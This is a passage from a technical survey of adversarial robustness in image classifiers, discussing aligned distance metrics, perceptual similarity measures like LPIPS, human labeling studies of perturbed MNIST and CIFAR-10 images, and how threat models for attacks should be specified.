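\mathrm{dist}(x, a_y) < \mathrm{dist}(x, a_c) \quad \text{for every } c \neq y,
$$

so the nearest example is $a_y$ and the answer is correct. This holds for every $x$, so the nearest-neighbor classifier is perfect. (The published proof goes through sequences of inputs, but the definition already contains the inequality.)

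For the other direction, suppose a classifier agrees with the oracle on every input. Let the distance between two inputs be 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned because the classifier is always right, so each input is at distance 0 from every input in its own class and at distance 1 from all others. To cover scribbles and noise as well, we have to treat "no label" as another class with its own stored example.

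This distance makes copying labels safe, because the ball of radius 1/2 around a 3 contains every possible 3 and nothing else. But to find out whether $x^*$ is in the ball, we need its correct label, and we wanted a distance so that we wouldn't have to ask for that label.

The lemma proves that anyone with an aligned distance for ImageNet could classify any image perfectly by comparing it with a thousand stored photographs. This does not prove that such a distance is impossible. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that we cannot hope for one in general, which is reasonable as long as nobody has a perfect classifier. Anyone who had a perfect classifier could use it in place of the classifier under test.

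### How much alignment asks for

Alignment is a very strong property, and ordinary distance can lack it even when the task is very easy. If the task is to say whether a number is above zero, 0.1 is 0.2 away from −0.1, which has a different label, but 0.8 away from 0.9, which has the same label. Ordinary distance is therefore misaligned with this task, so we can't infer how hard a task is from a misaligned distance.

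No norm is aligned with any realistic oracle. Suppose two inputs $p$ and $q$ of the same class are a distance $D$ apart, and some other inputs are outside that class. If inputs can vary continuously, the class has an edge, where some input $x$ inside the class is less than $D/2$ from some input $x_2$ outside it. By the triangle inequality, $x$ is at least $D/2$ from $p$ or from $q$, so it is farther from a member of its own class than from $x_2$. The argument also works for pixels with 256 levels if $p$ and $q$ are more than two one-level steps apart, because a series of such steps connects any image to any other.

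The pineapple example distinguishes natural images from the number line because it shows that the label can change within a distance at which most changes are meaningless. Tramèr and colleagues are right that norms are misaligned with human perception of natural images, but that misalignment alone doesn't distinguish the two.

The definition of alignment is demanding because it requires the nearest-neighbor classifier to be right whichever examples we store. On the number line, the classifier works under ordinary distance if we store 0.5 and −0.5. If we store 0.1 and −0.9 instead, it misclassifies −0.1, which is nearer to 0.1 than to −0.9.

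A much weaker condition is enough for the norm-bounded test to count only real errors. This condition, the label-preservation assumption, requires only that the label stay the same within the ball around each test input. If every number in the test set is at least 0.5 from zero, a radius of 0.4 satisfies it. Every failure is then a sensitivity error, and a model can pass the test without making any invariance errors.

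This local condition is limited as a replacement for the oracle because it gives no labels outside the balls. The test on the number line, for example, never checks the classifier at 0.05. Covering more inputs takes more labeled examples, and the number needed grows very quickly with the pixel count. Covering every possible 784-pixel image with $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 0.25 would take $2^{784}$ balls, or about $10^{236}$. Real digits occupy a tiny part of that space, but an attacker can choose images outside it.

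The other limit is that the distance alone can't tell us whether the condition holds at a given radius. Only the oracle can.

### Small distance and perceived similarity

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) used people's judgments to test whether a small distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to be similar. It is *necessary* if every pair of images that look alike has a small distance, and *sufficient* if every pair with a small distance looks alike.

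A small distance isn't necessary for two images to look alike, as slightly rotated and shifted images had already shown. Sharif and colleagues discuss two 32-by-32 color images, a dog and a horse, that look much the same after such a change, although a network then mislabels them. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 color values change, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance from the original is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, so an attack limited to small norms would exclude them.

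In a test of sufficiency, 399 people recruited online each labeled 25 images, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw images altered to fool a network but not people. A third saw images with changes of about the same size, designed to fool people as well. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the original label.

| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
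|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, MNIST | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $\ell_2$, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $\ell_\infty$, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The $\ell_0$ result is the clearest. A member of the team redrew the digits by hand, and participants were almost as confident about the redrawn digits as about the originals (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), so they evidently saw the redrawn images as different digits. On CIFAR-10, confidence fell to about 3 for the images in the last column, so many of them may have lost their label instead of gaining a new one. Participants could not report this because they had to choose one of the ten classes.

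The CIFAR-10 changes were also large. Sharif and colleagues chose the $\ell_2$ distance of 6 because they found no established limit, and they acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower thresholds. A 2020 study of perceptual attacks, described below, used an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, on the same dataset.

Sharif and colleagues also considered replacing norms with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 when two images are identical. SSIM can be high for images of different things and low for images of the same thing. A picture of one animal scored 0.89 against a picture of a different animal but only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. The rotated horse scored 0.36 against the original.

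Combining distances doesn't necessarily help. Requiring two distances to both be small still excludes every image that either one wrongly excluded, and accepting an image when either distance is small still admits every image that either one wrongly admitted.

### Distance in the oracle's own features

Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues had proposed to measure distance in the terms the oracle uses. They split the oracle into two steps. A function $g_O$ extracts the features that matter for the task, and a simple rule then turns the features into a label. The background pixels of a handwritten 0, for instance, don't affect what people read, so they needn't appear among the features. With $d_O$ for the distance between two sets of features, $x^*$ is an adversarial example if

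$$
f(x^*) \neq f(x), \qquad O(x^*) = O(x), \qquad d_O\big(g_O(x),\, g_O(x^*)\big) < \delta.
$$

This is a sensitivity error with a limit on how much the image changes from the oracle's point of view. In principle, it avoids the goldfinch problem, because the pineapple changes these features a lot and the noise changes them only a little.

The difficulty is finding $g_O$. For people, Wang and colleagues place the features in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, but this doesn't give a formula for $g_O$. In practice, they approximate the distance with a norm on pixel values. Since a simple rule maps the features to the label, anyone who could compute $g_O$ would need only that rule to classify an input.

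The framework is still useful for reasoning about why a classifier fails. Wang and colleagues call $f$ *strong-robust* if, with high probability, it gives the same answer to two inputs that have the same oracle label and are within $\delta$ of each other in the oracle's features. Their main theorem assumes that inputs close enough together in the features $f$ extracts almost always get the same answer from $f$. Under that assumption, $f$ is strong-robust if and only if inputs that are close in the oracle's features are also close in the features of $f$.

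They argue that one unnecessary feature is therefore enough to make a classifier fail strong-robustness, however accurate it is. Suppose the oracle uses only the sign of a feature $x_1$, while the classifier uses the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. In the data, both features are always 1 or both are −1, so the classifier makes no mistakes. An attacker who starts from $(1, 1)$ and lowers $x_2$ to −2 makes the sum negative, which changes the classifier's answer. Since $x_1$ hasn't changed, the distance in the oracle's features is zero, and no choice of $\delta$ excludes the attack.

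This works only if the extra feature affects the classifier's answer. A classifier that extracts $x_2$ but gives it zero weight is as safe as one that never computed it. Wang and colleagues use the result to explain why an image made to fool one network often fools others. They suggest that different networks tend to learn similar unnecessary features.

A classifier can also miss features that the oracle needs. Wang and colleagues count such a classifier as strong-robust if it extracts no unnecessary features, but they add that it cannot be accurate. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same label.

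However, a classifier that ignores a feature the oracle uses does not always have low accuracy. Suppose the oracle labels an input "yes" only if both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are positive, and the classifier uses only $x_1$. If the data contain only $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the classifier can have perfect test accuracy. It is also strong-robust, because two inputs that are close in both features are close in the first. Yet an attacker can change $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$, which the oracle labels "no" and the classifier still labels "yes".

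The definition misses this invariance error because it covers only changes that preserve the oracle's label. The same point is a sensitivity error from $(-1, -1)$, but that distance is also 2, so a small $\delta$ excludes it. A classifier can therefore ignore half of what determines the label and still be certified as robust under a definition that counts only small sensitivity errors.

Measuring distance in the oracle's features makes this blind spot worse. Redrawing a 3 as a 5 looks like a large change to people, even if it alters only 20 pixels. A limit on the perceived size of a change therefore excludes most invariance errors from the test, while a limit on a pixel norm still includes some.

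### Learned perceptual distances

Neural networks trained to classify images compute features of their own, and researchers have used these to approximate human perception. The best-known example is LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It runs both images through a network and compares the values computed inside. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of those values, rescaled so that no layer dominates, one version of the distance is

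$$
d(x, x^*) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|_2.
$$

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm ball with the set of images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. They used LPIPS as a computable way to approximate their ideal set, which contains every change that people cannot see. They deliberately excluded visible changes that preserve the class, such as a sticker-like patch on part of a photograph, so they were not looking for an aligned distance.

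To check the stand-in, they showed people an original image and an altered one for a second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it is much weaker evidence about any single image. Participants also said only whether the images differed, without naming what was in them.

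Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers against attacks limited by LPIPS. They tested the classifiers on a hundred ImageNet classes with five other kinds of attack, including slight warping, recoloring and JPEG-style distortion. They counted an image as correctly classified only if the classifier withstood all five.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
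| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5% |
| $\ell_2$ | 12.3% |
| LPIPS | 32.5% |

Attacks that people notice about equally have similar LPIPS distances but very different norms, so a single LPIPS radius can cover several kinds of change. This eases the problem Sharif and colleagues raised, that images can look alike but be far apart under a norm. But the best classifier's accuracy fell to 2.4% against the strongest attack limited by LPIPS.

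In one variant of the training, the classifier's own internal values define the distance, so the set of permitted changes shifts as the classifier learns. For the evaluation, Laidlaw and colleagues computed the distance with a separate AlexNet, so the classifier could not affect which changes were permitted.

A distance computed by a neural network can itself be attacked. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, had already shown that LPIPS fails in both directions:

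- They took a slightly noisy copy of a photograph and measured its LPIPS distance from the original. Without exceeding that distance, they changed the original until it looked completely different. On average, the result was about 16 times as far from the original in $\ell_2$ as the limit they had set.
- They changed photographs so little that people could hardly see a difference, yet the LPIPS distance rose to about three times the average between unrelated photographs.

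These are the same two errors, with a judgment of similarity in place of a class label. The first is an invariance error, because the distance barely changes even though people's judgment does. The second is a sensitivity error, because the distance changes while people's judgment stays the same.

The first result also means that the fixed-radius dilemma still applies to LPIPS. If an LPIPS ball contains an image that people place in another class, a classifier that is robust throughout the ball must mislabel that image. Kettunen and colleagues attacked versions of LPIPS built on VGG and SqueezeNet, so their figures may not hold for the AlexNet version.

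The proposed remedy, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over many random shifts, flips, color changes and reductions in size, along with some changes to the network. This cut the factor of 16 to 3 and the factor of 3 to 0.63. On ordinary distortions, E-LPIPS matched human choices of which of two images was closer to a third 69% of the time, about the same as LPIPS. Pixel-wise $\ell_2$ reached 63%, and individual people matched one another only about 74% of the time. The learned distances are clearly better than $\ell_2$ on such images, but LPIPS still failed on images built to mislead it.

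*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse a metric's ranking of which of two images is closer to a reference, while human opinion stays the same. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to the distance. It alters one of the images at each step but keeps the human similarity judgment collected for the unaltered version. This assumes that the alteration would not change the human judgment, which is the label-preservation assumption applied to similarity.

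Lemma 4 applies to all of these distances. If one of them were aligned, a single stored photograph per class would be enough to classify every image correctly. They also already depend on the oracle, since the AlexNet that agreed best with people was trained on ImageNet's labels. Labels aren't the only source of the improvement, though, because Laidlaw and colleagues found that even a network with random weights matched human perception better than $\ell_2$ did.

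*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* uses class labels more directly. Its measure, *projected displacement*, assigns each input a set of unsafe directions based on the data around it, and scores a change by how strongly it points along any of them. Two changes of equal norm can therefore get very different scores, and the one that comes closer to changing the class scores higher. In the paper's experiments, the measure was competitive with DreamSim, a recent neural model of perceptual similarity, at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. But the unsafe directions come from a finite dataset, so the scores for an attacker's new images are still estimates that only the oracle can check.

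## What people say about images inside the permitted distance

Only the oracle's labels can show whether a radius is safe, so the direct test is to make images within that radius and ask people what the images show. Tramèr and colleagues did this for MNIST in 2020, at radii that published defenses used at the time. The evidence for photographs is more recent and much more limited.

### Redrawn digits

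For each starting digit, their algorithm shifted, rotated, sheared and resized training images of other digits, then picked one that closely matched the starting digit. It then changed the starting digit toward that image. The $\ell_0$ version kept only the strokes that mattered, and the $\ell_\infty$ version changed each pixel's value by at most $\varepsilon$.

They ran the algorithm on 100 random test digits. One member of the team also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the distance limit. Neither process used a classifier, so the same images could be used to test any network.

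Forty people then labeled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered digit counted as having a new label if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a class other than the original.

| Images | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| $\ell_0$, automated | 55% |
| $\ell_\infty$ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| $\ell_\infty$ at 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
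| $\ell_\infty$ at 0.4, handmade | 88% |

The panel was reliable on ordinary digits. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. The verdicts on individual altered digits are less reliable, because 2,000 answers over at least 350 altered images average fewer than six per image. The successful $\ell_0$ changes were small, with a median of 25 pixels out of 784.

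These rates are minimums, because a digit that keeps its label after one change might still get a new one after a different change of the same size. The gap between 37% and 88% at the same radius suggests that the algorithm missed many changes that alter the label.

At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, about 88% of digits have a handmade image in their ball that people place in another class, so the oracle, which always agrees with people, would have a norm-bounded robust accuracy of at most about 12%. Goodfellow's overlapping balls had shown only that the label-preservation assumption fails for at least one digit at this radius. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, where those balls don't overlap, the oracle's robust accuracy would still be at most about 74%.

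### Networks that keep the old label

Tramèr and colleagues compared several networks' labels with the panel's, using only the digits the panel had relabeled. The table shows three of these networks. The undefended network was trained normally, Binary-ABS is a published MNIST defense, and the third network was adversarially trained at a radius of 0.3. The score columns show accuracy under attack, judged by the original labels. The agreement columns show the share of relabeled digits on which the network matched the panel's new label.

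| Network | Score at 0.3 | Agreement at 0.3 | Score at 0.4 | Agreement at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The undefended network has the worst score at both radii and agrees with people most often. The same was true of the $\ell_0$ images, where it agreed with the panel on 80% and five defended networks agreed on 27% to 58%.

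The samples are small. Only 21 digits changed label at 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% agreement is seven images. It got the other fourteen wrong, so ordinary training doesn't prevent invariance errors either. Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller change is less likely to alter a network's answer, even when it gives the digit a new label.

Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the evidence for this pattern by training otherwise similar networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained at very small radii, around 0.1, agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

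This goes beyond the errors that the fixed-radius dilemma forces on a classifier. A network trained to be robust at radius 0.2 scored only 6% under attack at 0.3, so robustness at 0.3 could have forced few errors. It still made more invariance errors at 0.3 than the undefended network.

### What the 87% certificate proved

Accuracy measured with an attack can overstate a network's robustness, because the attack may miss failures. A certificate rules this out by proving that the network gives the original label to every image in the ball. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the trade-off paper discussed earlier) with a certified accuracy of 87% at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, which means that such a proof exists for at least 87% of the test digits.

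On the 100 automated images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, in line with the certificate. It agreed with the panel's labels on 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with the panel on 12%.

A classifier that always repeated the old label would get almost exactly these figures. People gave a new label to 37 of the 100 automated images and to 88% of the handmade ones, so such a classifier would agree with them on 63% and 12%. Tramèr and colleagues describe the 12% as no better than chance. It is close to the 10% expected from guessing, but the network was consistently giving the label that had been right before someone redrew the digit.

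The proof is correct, but it covers only the network's answers. Whether those answers are right depends on the assumption that changes within the permitted distance preserve an image's label, which the panel found false for most of the handmade digits.

If 87% of digits have a certificate and 88% have a label-changing image within the same radius, at least 75% have both, and the certificate guarantees an invariance error within that radius of each of them. This follows without running the network. The 88% comes from only 50 digits, so the 75% is approximate, but a moderate sampling error would not change the conclusion. The network can still do well on the ordinary test set, which contains no such label-changing images.

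### Larger changes to photographs

A change of 0.4 moves a pixel by almost half its range. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, for each color value. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, divide CIFAR-10 radii into three groups:

- At 8/255 they consider changes imperceptible, so the label stays the same.
- At 16/255 some altered pictures look unchanged and others look partly like another class.
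- At 32/255 the changes are clearly visible and often give the picture a new label.

They illustrate these groups with example images, so the boundaries reflect the researchers' own judgment, not a survey. Tramèr and colleagues mention two projects that aimed for robustness at the largest radius, 32/255, and earlier work showing that changes of this size can turn an image of one CIFAR-10 class into an image of another. In the experiment by Sharif and colleagues described earlier, smaller changes of about 25/255 were enough to make most answers differ from the original label.

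How an altered picture looks also depends on the network under attack. Addepalli and colleagues note that attacks on adversarially trained networks tend to produce pictures that resemble the wrong class when the radius is large. If faint speckle doesn't change a network's label, an attack has to make the picture look more like an actual deer to get the label "deer".

Training at a large radius then becomes contradictory. In their example, an attack at 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but training still labels it "frog". They blame this conflict for the drop in accuracy on unaltered images when the radius used by four existing methods increases from 8/255 to 16/255.

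| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images, trained at 8/255 | Same, trained at 16/255 | Accuracy under attack at 16/255, trained at 8/255 | Same, trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 81.1% | 64.9% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| FAT | 84.4% | 75.3% | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| AWP | 80.5% | 71.6% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| TRADES | 80.5% | 75.3% | 19.3% | 10.1% |

The drop fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a bigger radius would make training harder even if every label stayed the same. With AWP and TRADES, training at 16/255 made the network worse even against attacks at 16/255, judged by the original labels. That looks at least partly like a failure of optimization, and Addepalli and colleagues cite a finding that the loss stops improving very early when the radius is large.

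Their own method trains conventionally up to 12/255 and then alternates between two kinds of altered image. The first comes from an attack that penalizes LPIPS distance, which is meant to keep the label intact, and the network is trained to make the same prediction as on the original. The second comes from an unrestricted search within the radius, and its target is a blend of the network's predictions on the original and on a more heavily altered version.

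That blend uses the network as a substitute for the oracle, so if the network already makes an invariance error on the heavily altered picture, its target will contain the same error. The LPIPS penalty also had a problem, because the standard AlexNet version of LPIPS could not separate label-preserving changes from label-changing ones at these radii. Addepalli and colleagues had to compute the distance with an adversarially trained network instead.

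### People's answers at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested whether people still see the original class in images altered by up to 8/255. They first trained what was then the most robust CIFAR-10 network, using 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic. It labeled 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. It therefore mislabeled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack.

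Three members of the research team labeled all 2,629 altered images. They had no time limit, had to choose one of the ten classes, and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labeled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the altered images.

The three people labeled 64% of the altered images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labeled 44% correctly. If people labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

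That 10% overstates the effect of the attack. People were 25% less accurate on the altered images than on the unaltered ones, so their accuracy on the unaltered ones was 85% to 89%, depending on whether the 25% is a proportion or a difference in percentage points. An average rater made roughly 950 mistakes on altered images, and would probably have made 300 to 400 of them without any attack. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the ones that fool a strong network are probably harder than most to label.

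Bartoldson and colleagues also classified the images one by one. They called an image *valid* if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. The remaining 727 are *invalid*. In 39% of these, which they call deceptive, most raters made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images are ambiguous, with no clear object.

| What one counts | Images | Share of the test set |
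|---|---|---|
| Altered images that fooled the network | 2,629 | 26.3% |
| Average rater's mistakes on them | about 954 | 9.5% |
| Invalid images | 727 | 7.3% |
| Deceptive images | about 284 | 2.8% |

The last row is the most comparable to the new-label rates for MNIST, because an ambiguous picture has lost its original label without gaining a new one. Even this comparison favors the attack, because two people out of three make a majority but fall short of the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required.

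Most of the network's failures at 8/255 were real. By the paper's lenient rule, people could still recognize the original class in 1,902 of the 2,629 images, or 72%. By this count, the copied label is wrong or doubtful for the other 28%, which a benchmark still records as failures.

### Failures that are not errors

The people and the network both changed their answer on the deceptive images, and to the same class, so these images are not invariance errors. The norm-bounded score counts the network's change as a failure.

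The two human studies found opposite mistakes in the same score. On MNIST, wrong answers from networks were counted as correct, and on CIFAR-10, a network's answers were counted as wrong even when people gave the same answers. The difference comes from how the researchers chose the images. Tramèr and colleagues built images to change people's answers and then checked whether the networks' answers changed too. Bartoldson and colleagues used images that had already changed the network's answer, so they could not have found an invariance error.

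Any invariance errors would be near the 7,371 images on which the network's answer did not change. The team did not label those images, and AutoAttack is not designed to change what people see in an image. The 90.46% is therefore an upper estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose correcting the benchmark by removing the invalid images, which raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. One could instead remove only the ambiguous images and count the deceptive ones as correct, since people agree with the network on those, which gives about 80%. Both corrections depend on attacks against this one network, and an attack on another network would produce different images.

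Bartoldson and colleagues also fit a formula for how robustness improves with more computing power and better data. The formula predicts that robustness would level off near 90% even if both improved without limit, which is close to the estimate for people. They take this match as evidence that invalid images make a perfect score impossible.

The match may be a coincidence. A network can score high without agreeing with people, because it can keep the original label on a picture that everyone now reads differently. The certified MNIST network did this and scored at least 87% on a test where the oracle could not have scored much above 12%. A perfect score is impossible only if the balls around two differently labeled images overlap.

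### Other evidence from photographs

Evidence from other photographs supports the same conclusion but is less systematic. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, Gaziv and colleagues misled people with small $\ell_2$ changes to ImageNet photographs, more easily when the attack had targeted a robust network. Elsayed and colleagues attacked ordinary networks and generally found the effect only when people had to answer quickly.

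Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two images altered by at most 8/255. Given a few classes to choose from, most of the audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as his model had. Two images and a short list of options provide only limited evidence. Fort was also defending the model against a published attack, which had exceeded the limit by up to twenty times because of a programming error.

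Researchers disagree about whether changes of 8/255 are invisible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people that used this radius for its example of a "highly perturbed image". Participants judged whether pictures had been altered, so the survey doesn't test whether the altered pictures kept their labels.

### Whether MNIST is a special case

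The obvious objection to the MNIST study is that its radii are unusually large. A radius of 0.4 is about thirteen times the CIFAR-10 limit, so it unsurprisingly leaves enough room to redraw a digit. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples. They used it because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust at non-negligible radii, and they predicted that other tasks would show the same problem once they had strongly robust networks.

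Comparing the raw radii exaggerates the difference between the datasets, because photographs lack MNIST's wide gap between inked and blank pixels. A brown deer against brown grass may differ very little from its background. Addepalli and colleagues found that an image's contrast is related to whether an attack can change its label within a given radius.

A fairer comparison is between a network's score and the highest score the oracle could get at the same radius. A network that scores higher than that must be making invariance errors.

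CIFAR-10 networks have improved a great deal since Mądry and colleagues reported 46% in 2017. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives 75.28% as the highest score at 8/255 among the models listed on RobustBench. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) built the model with that score, in *MeanSparse*, by adding a step to a finished network. The step replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. The previous record was 73.71%, set by Bartoldson and colleagues.

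| Test | Highest possible score for the oracle | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST at 0.4 | about 12% | at least 87%, certified |
| MNIST at 0.3 | about 74% | 92% under attack |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | about 93% | 75.28% under attack |

The objection is right about the present CIFAR-10 benchmark in one respect. Both MNIST networks score above the oracle's limit, which the best CIFAR-10 network does not, so its score alone gives no reason to think it makes invariance errors. (The two scores under attack are upper bounds, and only the certified one is proven.)

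However, the 93% is only an upper limit, because it reflects only label changes that were a by-product of attacks on one network, as judged by three people. On MNIST at 0.4, the automated images alone would have put the limit at 63%, but it fell to 12% once a person set out to change the labels.

A similar effort on photographs could also lower the CIFAR-10 limit, though it is hard to edit a photograph by hand without changing any color value by more than 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using a moderately robust network to find the changes, since attacks on such networks already produce pictures that resemble other classes. People would then have to label the resulting images, including those for which the tested network's output did not change.

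## What a threat model has to specify

The human studies of MNIST and CIFAR-10 found opposite mistakes because their attacks had different goals. A *threat model* specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions, and a claim that a classifier is robust means little without one.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, treat a threat model as the rules of a game between an attacker and a defender. If the oracle decides who wins, the rules have to settle five points:

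- *The starting input.* The attacker may have to begin with a random test input, may choose one, or may build an input from nothing.
- *The permitted changes.* The rules can limit how far the attacker moves, or require that certain content survive.
- *The goal.* Some attackers gain from any wrong answer, others only from a particular one. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a face-recognition lock, who gains nothing by being mistaken for someone else who is also locked out.
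- *The labeler.* A panel, a sandbox or some other stand-in for the oracle has to label the changed input.
- *Inputs without a label.* The rules must say whether the attacker wins, loses or has to try again when the oracle gives the no-label answer.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. Fenaux and Kerschbaum divide this into knowledge of the model, the data, the training and the defense. Such knowledge makes errors easier to find but does not change which inputs are errors.

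Gilmer and colleagues sort the attacker's options into five groups and look for a real attack that fits each.

| Rule | Starting input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | given | anything people can't tell apart from the start | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | given | any change that keeps the content | an illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to escape copyright detection |
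| Non-suspicious input | none | anything that seems ordinary to people | an advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | none | anything that carries the required content | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | none | anything | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

How a threat model treats inputs that the oracle can't label matters for voice assistants. Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier work on sounds that people can't understand but that devices execute as commands. If the oracle can only name a command or decline to label the input, it gives these sounds no label. A rule that discards unlabeled inputs, as Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance error does, would therefore discard all of these attacks. The same rule does little harm for spam, because an unreadable message doesn't advertise anything.

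### Two routes to the same spam

Suppose a filter labels each message "spam" or "legitimate", and the correct label is the one most recipients would choose. A spammer wants the filter to accept a message that recipients would call spam, such as a fake delivery notice that asks for money.

The spammer can arrive at this message in two ways. They can disguise blocked spam until the filter accepts it, which is a sensitivity error because only the filter's answer changes. Or they can edit a genuine delivery notice into a fraud that the filter still accepts, which is an invariance error because only the correct label changes.

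If changes were unlimited, a search could find the fake notice from either blocked spam or accepted messages, but a limit may put it within reach of only one of these starting points. Suppose the notice has 60 words, of which 6 differ from the genuine notice and 52 differ from the closest message the filter blocks. A defender who starts from blocked spam and tries every change of up to 10 words will never see the fake notice. A defender who starts from accepted messages will see it but has to label it again, whereas the norm-bounded test would copy the label "legitimate" from the genuine notice and count the filter's acceptance as correct.

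Testing only accepted messages isn't enough either. A lightly disguised advertisement might be 3 words away from a blocked message and 55 words away from any accepted one.

The spammer's goal does not determine the kind of error, as the table shows for starting messages that the filter labels correctly.

| Starting message | The filter ends up accepting spam | The filter ends up blocking legitimate mail |
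|---|---|---|
| Blocked spam | sensitivity error | invariance error |
| Accepted legitimate mail | invariance error | sensitivity error |

A spammer wants only the errors in the middle column, while someone who wants a rival's mail to disappear wants those in the last. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email is worse than receiving an unwanted one. A single error rate for the filter does not separate these two kinds of error.

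Most spammers have no starting message. They can write one from scratch, as long as it carries the advertisement and gets past the filter. The content-constrained rule describes this directly, and it covers the fake notice whichever message it resembles.

### Four specifications

A defender testing a classifier can choose from at least four kinds of rule, which differ mainly in how they determine the label of a changed input.

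| Rule | Can find | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radius, below every label-change distance | sensitivity errors near test inputs | invariance errors and all larger changes | showing that the radius is safe |
| A separate radius for each input | sensitivity errors, farther out where there is room | invariance errors | showing that each radius is safe |
| Changes that preserve content or function | sensitivity errors at any distance | invariance errors, and changes nobody thought to permit | checking that the content survived |
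| Any input that people agree on | both kinds | errors on inputs that people disagree about | several people's time for every submission |

### One radius for every input

If the radius is smaller than every test input's distance to the nearest label change, every failure that the norm-bounded test finds is a real error. Once someone has established such a radius, a computer can run the test on its own.

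A radius shared by all inputs must be smaller than the shortest label-change distance among them. Suppose 99 of 100 inputs have a label-change distance of 0.4 and the last has one of 0.05. The radius must then be below 0.05, so the test checks only a small part of the region where the other 99 inputs keep their labels. The problem can be worse for text. Changing one account number makes a genuine payment request fraudulent, so the request's label-change distance is a single word. The radius must then be zero, which means the test measures only ordinary accuracy.

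One could accept a few bad inputs in exchange for a larger radius. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, the workshop paper that led to *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* by Chowdhury and Urner (2022), bounds the resulting excess error. If at most 2% of inputs lie within the radius of the most accurate possible classifier's decision boundary, that classifier's robust error is at most two percentage points above the lowest possible robust error. The ordinary error of the most robust classifier is also at most two points above the lowest possible ordinary error.

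Past that point, the robust score can abruptly become misleading. Suppose the only inputs are the numbers 0 and 1, equally common, with the correct labels "no" and "yes". A classifier that switches from "no" to "yes" at 0.5 has a perfect robust score at a radius of 0.49. At 0.51 the balls around the two numbers overlap, and its score is zero. No classifier can score above 50% at this radius. One that always answers "no" reaches that maximum, and so does one that switches at 0.52, even though only the second labels both numbers correctly.

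### A radius for each input

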